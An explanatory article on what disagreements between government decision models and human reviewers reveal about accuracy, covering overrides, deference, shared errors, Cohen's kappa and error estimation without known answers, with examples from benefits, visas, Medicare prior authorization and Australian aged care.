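# When Models and Reviewers Disagree in Government Decisions: Overrides, Retraining and the Evidence of Reliability

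## What happens when a model and a reviewer disagree about an application?

Government agencies often use a computer model to help decide applications for benefits, visas, medical care and similar entitlements. The model may recommend an answer, sort the files by difficulty or approve the simplest ones outright. An official or clinician then reviews some or all of the cases and sometimes disagrees with the model. Agencies can treat a record of these disagreements as evidence of how reliable the model is and, if the model learned from past cases, use the record to train the next version. Both uses depend on an assumption about who was right, and often nobody finds out whether that assumption was correct.

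A *recommendation* is the model's proposed answer for one application, which in the simplest setting is either approve or deny. A *reviewer* is the official or clinician who sees the case and may confirm or change that answer. An *override* is a reviewer's final decision that differs from the recommendation. These terms apply to single cases. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and similarly used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This sense does not cover public task forces that debate whether an agency should have the algorithm at all.

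### One application, from submission to final decision

Suppose a hypothetical benefit goes to anyone whose income averaged less than $1,500 a month over the past three months. A woman who applies earned $1,200, then $1,250, then $1,900 because of overtime. Her average is $1,450, so she qualifies. But the online form records only the latest month's income, so the model uses $1,900 and recommends denial.

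The file goes to a reviewer. If he opens her payslips, he will work out the average and approve her. That is an override, and an analyst can count it later if the agency kept both the recommendation and the final decision. If he is busy, he may defer to the model and deny her. *Deference* means accepting a recommendation without independently reaching the same answer. The woman then suffers a *false denial*, the refusal of someone who qualifies. (A *false approval* is the opposite mistake.) This is also a *shared error*, because the model and the reviewer gave the same wrong answer, and her case looks like any other agreement in the agency's statistics.

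Disagreement can also enter before the model has produced anything. The best description of this comes from bail rather than benefits decisions. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States and visited eight jurisdictions. In Virginia, a pretrial officer who departs from the risk tool's recommendation has to give the court a written justification, which leaves a record. Many of the workers Riley met also admitted to steps that they understood to shift the tool's inputs or outputs, and some of those steps left no digital trace. Other inputs leave room for judgment. The Virginia tool's employment factor has a threshold of 20 hours of work a week, and one officer told Riley that he did not care whether the job came with tax paperwork, so a stricter colleague could score the same defendant differently.

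Riley calls all of these interventions overrides. The narrower definition above leaves out changed inputs because, once the officer has adjusted the input, the model's recommendation matches the officer's decision. If a clerk entered $1,450 as the woman's latest income, the model would recommend approval. The woman would receive her money, but nobody studying the overrides would learn that the model mishandles overtime.

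Suppose instead that the reviewer deferred and she got a refusal. The agency's next chance to notice a mistake is a quality check, in which a second official looks again at some of the finished cases. This official reviews the final decision, so the check can expose an error that the model and the first reviewer shared. Agencies use different standards for their checks. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, explains in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that it routinely reviews its tools to check that their results are consistent with those of applications that went through full human review. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance program Medicare, audits the companies in its prior authorization pilot for consistency with Medicare's coverage criteria, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

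The applicant can also send the application back with better documents or appeal. In the Medicare pilot, a doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and, when resubmitting, can ask to discuss it with a fellow clinician. A reversal at this stage may not mean the first decision was wrong, because the file has often changed. If the applicant adds two payslips that the reviewer never had, the new approval does not show that he misread the old papers.

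Appeals are also limited as evidence because they expose false denials but not false approvals. People who are refused a benefit have a reason to appeal, though many will not, while people who receive one by mistake have no reason to complain. A successful appeal overturns the agency's decision, which may have been the model's answer, the reviewer's or both, and only the stored recommendation can show which. Appeals can still cost the decision-maker money. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported that a contractor in the Medicare pilot loses its payment for a case that the patient wins on appeal.

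Suppose the reviewer did override the denial, and a year later a match against tax records shows that the woman had left a second job, worth $200 a month, off her form. Her true average was $1,650. The reviewer's decision fit the papers but was wrong on the facts, and the model had recommended the right answer by accident. The agency would probably run that match only on the people it pays, so it would learn nothing similar about those it turned away. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which outcome data exist only for the cases that the agency decided one way.

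### Four ways to divide the work

Whether a reviewer has any chance to disagree depends on how the agency splits the job between the model and its staff.

In the simplest arrangement, the model makes a recommendation and a person decides every case. Virginia's bail system, another example from outside benefits, works roughly this way. The tool recommends release or detention based on the defendant's risk level and type of charge, the pretrial officer may override that recommendation, and a judge makes the final decision. Each case then has both a model's recommendation and a human decision, so an analyst can compare the two across the whole caseload.

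Other agencies let the model approve the easy cases and leave the rest to people. For Canadian visitor records, the permits that let visitors extend their stay, a tool approves the eligibility of routine applications. Officers decide the eligibility of all others, run the security checks and can overturn the tool's approvals. The tool does not refuse applications or recommend refusal, and IRCC expects officers to approve most of the files the tool passes to them. An analyst who treated "sent to an officer" as "recommended for denial" would wrongly count thousands of approvals as overrides.

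A third possibility is for people to review only the denials that the model proposes. The Medicare pilot requires a clinician to review every denial, while CMS's stated aim is automatic approval wherever possible. Under such a scheme, reviewers can change a denial to an approval but not the reverse, so nobody catches a false approval at the first decision.

Finally, people may supply the inputs but have no power to change the result. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, assessors of older Australians who apply for home care enter their findings into a government tool but cannot change the level of support its algorithm assigns, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, wants the law to lift this restriction. An override rate of zero in such a system reflects the design of the software, and people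 express disagreement through complaints, requests for review and the inputs instead. Australian assessors may soon have more scope to change the inputs. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a new function that lets them reopen and amend an assessment, though they still cannot overrule the tool.

A department can divide decisions between systems and officers in more than one way. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorization, where the system makes the entire approval decision on some applications, and overseas visitor visas, where an officer always makes the final decision. A single department-wide override rate would mix decisions that an officer could have changed with decisions that no officer saw.

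### Fixed rules and models trained on past cases

The word "model" covers two kinds of software, and an override has different consequences in each.

In a fixed-rule system, people write a rule, such as "Approve if average income is below $1,500", and the computer applies it. When a reviewer disagrees with the result, the input may be wrong, the programmer may have coded the rule badly, or the reviewer may think the rule itself gives a poor answer in this case. A hundred overrides of the same kind might persuade someone to fix the form or amend the regulation, but the system keeps giving the same answer until someone does.

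A trained model learns which features of past applications went together with approval or refusal, then scores new applications by their resemblance to the old ones. IRCC gives the example of a tool that scans a large number of previously reviewed applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. *Retraining* means refitting such a model on newer cases, often with reviewers' decisions as the answers for it to learn, and fixed-rule systems have no equivalent step. A reviewer's decision can therefore become part of the next version of the model, whether the reviewer overrode the model or deferred to it.

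The Australian home care tool uses fixed rules. HelloCare (2025) reported that the responsible department insists the tool is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence, although critics call it a black box. According to an internal email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the law requires officials to decide a person's classification by criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. In Canada, IRCC uses only officer-written rules for work permit extensions, but a mixture of officer-written and machine-learned rules for visitor visas.

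In Canada, IRCC describes all its rules for sorting and deciding applications, including the learned ones, as if-then statements that staff can read. It says the system does not create or adopt new rules on its own. Between updates, a learned rule of this kind behaves just like a fixed one. Unlike a fixed rule, it comes from earlier human decisions and inherits any mistakes in them.

### Three meanings of "correct"

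To ask whether an override was right, one needs a standard, and agencies use at least three.

The strictest standard is the answer that the governing rules require on the full facts, which is what *correct decision* means here unless qualified. CMS applies a version of this standard when it tells contractors that a request must meet all applicable Medicare rules and policies before they approve it. The standard is hard to apply because the full facts may not be known. The woman with the overtime qualified on her payslips, but not once a tax match showed that she had a second job. Without the match, everyone would have continued to rely on the payslips.

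A more convenient standard is what a senior reviewer would decide. An agency can get an experienced official's answer on any file within a day, without waiting for facts that may never emerge. That answer is more useful under *blind review*, where the reviewer has not seen the model's recommendation and so cannot rely on it. IRCC's approach comes close to this standard, since it defines routine cases as those that an officer would very likely approve and compares its tools' results with full human review. This comparison measures agreement with officers, so a tool will pass if it misreads some kind of document in the same way that officers as a group do.

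The remaining standard is what happened later, such as whether the defendant returned to court, the visitor left on time, or the patient got worse without the treatment. Outcomes can be hard to interpret, though they seem the natural test for a tool that makes predictions. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), health researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states in the Medicare pilot with the rest of the country. They found that visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to baseline in the first six months, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the drop does not show whether the refusals were correct. In other places, outcome data are missing altogether.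 Aged Care Insite carried the complaint that no studies show how well Australia's integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

These standards diverge for reasons that better data would only partly fix. One reason is that many governing rules are loosely worded. Green distinguishes rules, which have clear definitions and consequences, from standards, which give officials discretion to respond to the circumstances of a case. Officials who deal directly with the public have to treat everyone equally but also as individuals, and Green, drawing on older studies of bureaucracy, accepts that there is no objectively right balance between the two. An income limit of $1,500 leaves a senior reviewer little room for judgment, but two competent reviewers could faithfully apply a test such as "needs substantial help at home" and reach different decisions.

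Even when a rule is clear, the people who apply it may also think it gives the wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that Australian assessors cannot change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. A classification can follow the prescribed method exactly and still seem clearly wrong to the nurse who visited the person at home. Whether the classification or the nurse is correct depends on the standard used, so an agency that does not name its standard can defend almost any result.

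Timing causes a third kind of divergence. Suppose the woman had no second job, but won a promotion a week after her approval and never needed the money. The payment would look wasted in hindsight, but it would still be correct because the rule concerned her income on the day she applied. The tax match, by contrast, revealed a fact that was already true on that day, so it changed what the rule required. Such information can correct the record of a decision, while later events are mostly evidence about whether the policy was good.

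### Counting the disagreements

In a second invented case, an agency receives 10,000 benefit applications. The model makes a recommendation on each one, and a reviewer who can see the recommendation makes the final decision. The model recommends denying 1,000 applications and approving 9,000. Reviewers reverse 400 of the recommended denials and 400 of the recommended approvals.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer denies | Total |
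|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Model recommends denial | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The *disagreement rate* is the share of cases in which the model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision differ. Here it is (400 + 400) / 10,000, or 8 percent.

The bottom row and the right-hand column hold the same totals. The model proposed 9,000 approvals and the reviewers granted 9,000. But 800 people received a different answer from the one the model proposed, which a manager who compared only the totals would miss. Calculating the rate requires records that pair the model's answer with the reviewer's in each case.

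The 8 percent figure also combines two very different rates. Reviewers reversed 40 percent of the recommended denials and about 4.4 percent of the recommended approvals. If the agency had shown them only the proposed denials, it could have accurately reported the same 400 reversals as either 40 percent of the cases they reviewed or 4 percent of all applications. Readers therefore need to know which cases are in the denominator to interpret a disagreement rate.

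Some decisions also have more than two possible outcomes. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) provides for partial approvals and dismissals as well as approvals and refusals, and the Australian tool assigns one of eight levels of funding. An agency has to decide in advance whether a partial approval counts as a disagreement with a recommendation to approve in full, and whether a difference of one funding level should count as much as a difference of five.

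The table does not show which decisions were correct. The 400 applicants whom the model would have denied but reviewers approved may all have qualified, or few of them may have. Some of the 9,200 agreements may be shared errors. Separating right from wrong decisions in each of the four cells would require eight numbers, and the agency's records supply only four.

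## What does a disagreement rate show about accuracy?

The agency in the benefit example knows that its model and reviewers disagreed on 800 of 10,000 applications, but it wants to know how often the model was wrong. A little algebra relates the two figures and shows what other information the agency needs.

If every application has one correct decision, approve or deny, each case falls into one of four groups: the model and the reviewer are both right, only the model is wrong, only the reviewer is wrong, or both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong, they have made the same decision, so the case counts as an agreement.

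Let D be the disagreement rate, m the model's error rate, h the (human) reviewers' error rate and s the rate of shared errors, each as a share of all cases. The model alone is wrong in m − s of the cases and the reviewer alone in h − s. Adding the two gives

D = m + h − 2s

The identity subtracts the shared errors twice because each one counts in both m and h but produces no disagreement. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the same identity in another form, where the shared error rate equals the average of the two error rates minus half the disagreement rate.

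Medicine has a similar problem when a manufacturer compares a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an invented example with 220 patients in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The new test is wrong for 8 patients and the older test for 15, including 7 patients for whom both are wrong. The identity gives 8 + 15 − (2 × 7) = 9 disagreements, which matches the FDA's table. Investigating only those nine patients would reveal one of the new test's mistakes and miss the other seven, which are among the 211 patients on whom the tests agree.

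The identity fails when there are more than two possible answers. For example, if the model recommends denial and the reviewer approves in part when full approval is correct, they disagree and both are wrong. The arithmetic below applies only to decisions with two possible answers.

### What an 8 percent rate allows

The identity means the two error rates, m and h, cannot differ by more than D, because every disagreement is either a model-only error or a reviewer-only error. In the benefit example, neither side can be more than 8 percentage points more accurate than the other. One side is wrong in every disagreement, so m + h must also be at least 8 percent, and at least one side must err in at least 4 percent of cases.

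Neither fact sets an upper limit on the model's error rate. In principle, all 9,200 agreements could be shared errors, which would make the model wrong at least 92 percent of the time. Nobody would believe that of a working benefits office, but they would doubt it because of what else they know about the office, not because of the disagreement rate.

Knowing how often reviewers err narrows the range of possible error rates for the model. Suppose an earlier study of fully investigated files found that reviewers err in 6 percent of cases, or 600 of the 10,000. Rearranging the identity gives the model's error rate, m = D − h + 2s, which is 2 percent plus twice the shared error rate. The model may share none, some or all of the reviewers' errors, so its error rate could be anywhere from 2 to 14 percent.

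| Reviewer errors that the model shares | Model errors | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 600 | 200 | 2% |
| About 14 (independent errors) | About 230 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 800 | 8% |
| All 600 | 1,400 | 14% |

Each extra shared error adds two errors to the model's total. The model is wrong in the shared case, and because that case is no longer a disagreement, the model must also be wrong in another case that the reviewer gets right to keep the number of disagreements at 800.

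A manager who reads "92 percent agreement" as "92 percent accurate" may be unknowingly assuming the case in the third row. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula that implies agreement equals accuracy when the second party's error rate is exactly twice the shared error rate. In the paper's example, two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) each get two of four cases right. They share one error and agree on two cases, so the agreement rate equals accuracy even though the classifier used as the check is no better than a coin toss.

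The manager might instead be assuming that reviewers are never wrong, which also gives a model error of 8 percent. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, noted that treating a physician's diagnoses as correct makes a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are. In a later review, Walter and Irwig made the same objection to assuming that a senior clinician is always right. The table shows that the bias can also go the other way, making the model look better than it is, if the model shares more than half of the reviewers' errors.

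Investigating all 800 disagreements would show the agency whether the model or the reviewers are more accurate, but not how often either is wrong. Suppose the model turns out to be right in 300 of them and the reviewers in 500. The model then makes exactly 200 more errors than the reviewers, a gap of 2 points, but its error rate could still be 5 percent or 15 percent. On some measures, even the ranking can remain unknown. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) deals with F1, a score that combines the share of actual positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. F1 depends partly on positives that both classifiers found, so correct answers for the disagreements alone may not show which classifier scores higher.

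Errors in uncontested cases can be a noticeable part of the total. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label products for online shops, counting only the mistakes found in contested cases gave an error rate of 7.4 percent. Experts also checked 400 uncontested cases and found 12 mistakes, which raised the estimate to 9.5 percent.

### Why errors are unlikely to be independent

An analyst who does not know the shared error rate may assume that the errors are independent, meaning that reviewers are no more likely to be wrong on the cases the model gets wrong than on any others. The shared error rate is then m × h. Putting this into the identity and solving for m gives

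m = (D − h) / (1 − 2h)

For the benefit example this is 0.02 / 0.88, or 2.3 percent, close to the bottom of the possible range. With the disagreement rate fixed at 8 percent, the formula gives the model a lower estimated error rate when reviewers make more errors. If reviewers err in 4 percent of cases, the model's estimated error rate is 4.3 percent, but if they err in 7 percent, it falls to 1.2 percent. If they err in 9 percent, the estimate is negative, which would prove that the errors were not independent.

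A model and a reviewer who read the same file probably don't make errors independently. An incomplete form, like the one in the overtime example, can lead both to the same error. A model trained on officers' past decisions may also have learned their habits, including the bad ones.

The formula gives the wrong answer when the model and the reviewers find the same cases hard, even if nothing else links their errors. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 files lack an important document. The model and the reviewers each get 40 percent of these wrong, and their errors within this group are independent. Neither makes any errors on the other 9,000. Each side then makes 400 errors, of which 160 are shared, so they disagree on 400 + 400 − 320 = 480 cases. An analyst who knew that reviewers err in 4 percent of cases would use the formula to estimate the model's error rate at just under 0.9 percent, when it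 is actually 4 percent.

Some of the best recent measurements of shared error come from another field, where researchers use large language models (LLMs) to judge other models' answers. They can give many judges the same items and compare the verdicts with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The paper estimated that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

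A caseworker and a benefits model have less in common than two language models, so these figures do not carry over to government offices. But even judges that are not alike can err on the same items because those items are hard. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges contradicted the human reference answer, and cautioned that differences in item difficulty can produce such clusters even when the judges share no particular flaw. Similarly, a model and an official could both get a case wrong because papers are missing from the file.

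Deference adds further shared errors. Blind review removes this cause but leaves the others, since a blind reviewer still reads the same incomplete file.

### Denials and approvals

Reviewers in the benefit example reversed 40 percent of recommended denials but only 4.4 percent of recommended approvals, and the identity also holds within each group. They reversed 400 of the 1,000 recommended denials, so either the model or the reviewers must be wrong in at least 200 of those cases. For recommended approvals, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 200 in 9,000, or about 2 percent. An agency that published only the overall rate would conceal that either the model or the reviewers are wrong in at least a fifth of recommended denials.

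The FDA's guidance illustrates the same point with two invented tests. Each agrees with an older test on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5 percent. Test A is negative for 19 of the 59 patients whom the older test calls positive, while test B is negative for only 1 of 41. Test A would miss many more of the patients whom doctors currently treat as ill, but a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same agreement rate for both. The FDA therefore recommends reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately.

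The agreement rate also depends on which side's decisions are used as the denominator. Test A and the older test share 40 positives, which is 68 percent of the older test's 59 positives but 98 percent of test A's 41. In the benefit example, the two calculations give the same rate because the model and the reviewers each denied 1,000 people. If the reviewers had denied 2,000, the two rates of agreement on denials would differ by a factor of two.

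The contrast between 40 percent and 4.4 percent does not by itself show that the model is biased toward refusal. Suppose 9,000 applicants qualify and 1,000 do not, and a model is wrong about 4 percent of each group. It will deny 360 people who qualify and 960 who do not, so 27 percent of its denials are wrong. It will approve 8,640 people who qualify and 40 who do not, so fewer than 1 percent of its approvals are wrong. The model is equally accurate with both groups, but its denials are less reliable than its approvals because most applicants qualify. Reviewers who corrected every mistake would reverse denials far more often than approvals. An agency has good reason to look harder at proposed denials even if the model is not biased.

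### Cohen's kappa

Analysts often summarize agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, a number that makes allowance for the agreement two parties would reach by chance. As *Beyond kappa* explains, the calculation starts with the observed agreement, here 92 percent. It then works out the agreement to expect if the two parties kept their overall shares of approvals and denials but made their decisions without any relation to each other. In the benefit example each side approves 90 percent and denies 10 percent, so the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the parties actually achieved:

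kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common denials are. In the table, the disagreement rate stays at 8 percent, split equally between the two directions, and only the share of applications that each side denies changes.

| Share denied by each side | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
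|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

The same thing happens with real ratings. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reexamined a dataset in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no answer for 53 of 60 eyes. Because 52 of those shared answers were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. Splitting the 53 shared answers into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised it to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as the kappa paradox and notes that it can arise because one outcome is very common or one of the evaluators favors it.

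The low values are less paradoxical than they look. In the bottom row of the table, the model and the reviewers each deny 500 people but agree on only 100 of them, so a kappa of 0.16 reasonably reflects how little they agree on whom to refuse. Comparisons become misleading when two programs have different denial rates, or when one program's denial rate changes over time. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy. It counts shared errors as agreement, so a reviewer who copied every recommendation would score a perfect 1.

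### Estimating error without known answers

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate error rates from patterns of agreement alone. This is hard because one table of model answers against reviewer decisions has too few independent counts to determine all the unknowns. There are five unknowns: a false approval rate and a false denial rate for both the model and the reviewers, and the number of applicants who truly qualify. The table has four counts, but they must add up to the caseload, so only three are independent.

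Hui and Walter solved this problem by applying the same two tests to two populations, one with a lower rate of the condition than the other. Their method assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both populations, so the second population adds three more facts but only one more unknown, its own share of people with the condition. With six facts and six unknowns, the equations can be solved, but a mirror-image answer with the sick and healthy labels swapped fits the data equally well. The analyst has to rule it out by assuming that at least one of the tests is better than chance.

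Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. The method estimated that about 3 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second were truly positive, and that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of true cases and Tine 3.1 percent. The sanatorium researchers had separately tried both tests on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and found miss rates of 3.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively. The estimates are close to these rates, but the check covered only missed cases and came from the same sanatorium study that supplied one of the two groups.

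A benefits agency could try this with two regions in which different shares of applicants qualify. It would need three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists for a veterinary use of the method. The share who qualify must differ between the regions, the model and the reviewers must each have the same error rates in both regions, and their errors must be independent among applicants with the same true answer. The assumption of equal error rates would fail if one region had more self-employed applicants with complicated files. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the judgments of a model and a reviewer who look at the same payslips are much more closely related.

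A year earlier, Dawid and Skene had published a method for larger groups of raters in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). It estimates each rater's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. The method treats the true answer for each file as an unknown and gives every rater a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater says "deny" when the truth is "approve". It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, uses that guess to estimate each rater's reliability, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the figures settle. With two-way decisions, three raters on the same files are enough in one population, because their combined decisions give seven independent proportions from which to estimate seven unknowns.

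Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give the formula, which again assumes independence because it multiplies the raters' probabilities together for each file. They also warn that the standard procedure often gives error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable, and offer a version that starts from a mild expectation that raters do better than chance.

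Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each file has a single true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) considers it the right tool when disagreement comes from error but a poor fit when the disagreement is informative. The assumption holds fairly well for an income limit but may not for a test such as "needs substantial help at home", where the method would count one of two reasonable assessors who disagree as mistaken.

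Deference distorts the estimates from these methods more than anything else. If reviewers copied every recommendation in both regions, Hui and Walter's method would find no disagreement and estimate that neither the model nor the reviewers ever err. Partial deference is harder to spot. Suppose that a model errs in 8 percent of cases, and that reviewers open half of the files at random, decide those perfectly and accept the recommendation on the rest. They will disagree with the model in 4 percent of cases. The counts would look almost the same if the reviewers were flawless and the model erred in 4 percent of cases, so the method would estimate the model's error rate at about 4 percent and miss the reviewers' errors entirely.

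Adding a third rater may not help. When two raters share mistakes, a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence, so both look more accurate than they are and the third looks less accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three language models, two of them closely related, in which the standard calculation picks the wrong answer even when given each judge's true error rates. An agency that combined ratings from its model, a reviewer who saw the model's recommendation and a blind reviewer could therefore wrongly conclude that the blind reviewer was unreliable.

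Newer methods allow for some dependence, but analysts have to specify it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises them to use their knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones are related. The FDA is more skeptical, noting that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates. It recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions. These estimates could vary widely for an agency whose reviewers see the model's recommendation.

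### What a change in the rate can mean

If an agency's disagreement rate rises from 8 percent to 12 percent over a few months, the agency should first check whether the change is larger than chance would produce. With 10,000 cases, random variation moves an 8 percent rate by about half a point in either direction, but in an office with 200 cases it can move the rate by nearly 4 points. That rise across all 10,000 cases is too large to be chance, so something has changed. It could be the model, the reviewers, the applicants or the rules.

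Disagreement can rise after a model update whether the model has become worse or better. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the model errs in 14 percent of cases, including all of the 6 percent in which the reviewers err. If engineers fix only the shared errors, the model's error rate falls from 14 to 8 percent, but disagreement rises from 8 to 14 percent because the reviewers still make those errors. The FDA gives the same warning about medical tests, since a new test that improves on an imperfect older one will disagree with it more.

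Changes among reviewers can raise or lower the disagreement rate even when the model's accuracy stays the same. The rate might rise because new training teaches staff to catch a mistake they used to miss, or because inexperienced recruits override good recommendations. It could fall if a heavier workload leaves reviewers less time to open files.

The disagreement rate also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose reviewers keep reversing 40 percent of recommended denials and 4.4 percent of recommended approvals, but a recession brings in more complicated applications and the model now recommends denying 2,000 people instead of 1,000. Disagreements rise to about 1,160, or 11.6 percent, even though reviewers treat each kind of recommendation as they did before. The rate can also fall this way. In an FDA example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients lowers disagreement between two tests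 from 4.1 to 2.5 percent, with no change in the accuracy of either test. An analyst can allow for part of this effect by applying the old reversal rates to the new mix of recommendations. In the recession example, that calculation accounts for nearly all of the rise to 12 percent.

A new rule can increase the disagreement rate overnight. If the government raises the income limit from $1,500 to $1,700 and nobody updates the model, it will keep recommending denial for applicants with incomes between the two limits. Reviewers who know the new rule will approve them. The model is now wrong about these applicants, even though it hasn't changed.

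A disagreement rate is still useful as an alarm because it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops the logic for language models that grade other models' work. If two judges disagree, they cannot both be perfect, and a pattern of disagreements can also rule out weaker claims about their accuracy. The paper examines 25 comparisons judged by both GPT-4 and a group of human graders, and shows that no possible set of correct answers would make both more than 50 percent accurate on every type of answer. At least one had to fall short, but the calculation could not identify which.

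An agency can use the same reasoning with the identity. Suppose it requires its model and its reviewers each to err in no more than 3 percent of cases. If both meet that target, they can disagree in at most 6 percent of cases, so a disagreement rate of 8 percent proves that at least one has missed it. This holds whether or not their errors are independent, but it assumes that each case has a correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts that the fault may lie in the test itself. In a benefits office, that could mean a rule so vague that both decisions are defensible.

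A low disagreement rate does not show that the model and reviewers are accurate. A rate of 2 percent could mean that both are accurate, or that the model is poor and reviewers have stopped checking it, so a sudden fall deserves as much attention as a sudden rise. Some errors would never affect the rate. If the model and reviewers both rely on an online form that omits two months of income, the agency can refuse people with overtime pay for years without a single disagreement.

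## Why do reviewers accept recommendations they might not have reached alone?

An agency's records rarely show whether a reviewer who accepted a recommendation checked the file or deferred to the model. Reviewers defer for several reasons, and whatever the reason, deferring lowers the disagreement rate without improving the model.

### What deference does to the disagreement rate

A third invented agency, which issues permits, receives 10,000 applications, and its model recommends the wrong answer in 1,000 of them. Under blind review, the agency's reviewers would correct 800 of these errors but wrongly reverse 450 of the model's 9,000 right answers. They would disagree with the model in 1,250 cases, or 12.5 percent.

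Now suppose reviewers can see the recommendations and accept 60 percent of them without opening the file. They pick these files at random and decide the rest exactly as they would have without seeing the recommendations.

| | Blind review of every file | 60% accepted unread |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model errors that reviewers correct | 800 | 320 |
| Right answers that reviewers reverse | 450 | 180 |
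| Disagreements | 1,250 (12.5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 650 | 860 |

The disagreement rate falls to 5 percent although the model is unchanged, and the agency makes 210 more wrong decisions. Shared errors rise from 200 to 680.

A manager who doesn't know about the unread files could wrongly conclude from the 5 percent disagreement rate that the model never made a mistake. These reviewers reverse 5 percent of the model's right answers when they read the files, so if they had read every file, a 5 percent rate would mean that all the model's answers were right.

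Real reviewers would probably choose which files to skip. They might skip the ones that look simplest, which would do less damage than skipping at random if those files really were simple.

### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the pull of an answer that someone sees before forming a judgment. A reviewer who reads "deny" at the top of the screen may go through the file looking for reasons to deny. *Automation bias* is a tendency to defer to automated systems and so examine the evidence less carefully. Green describes two kinds of error it leads to. In a permit office, an official makes an omission error if he overlooks an expired certificate because the system raised no alert. He makes a commission error if he notices that it has expired but still follows the system's advice to approve the permit.

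*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) tested how people handle recommendations in an online experiment with 292 participants. They made predictions and could take recommendations from either an algorithm or another participant. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 percent of the time, and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it if they could adjust its recommendations. But those who could make adjustments changed the algorithm's recommendations by less than the human ones. They were also less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far from the truth than when it was nearly right.

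A summary of the experiment, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), adds that participants neglected the larger errors whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. This suggests that telling staff to be more skeptical of computers would solve only part of the problem. One possible explanation is that people who find a question hard have little basis for recognizing bad advice. However, the participants were making predictions online, and a trained official with a file of documents may have better grounds for doubt.

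Three Dutch experiments tested more directly whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

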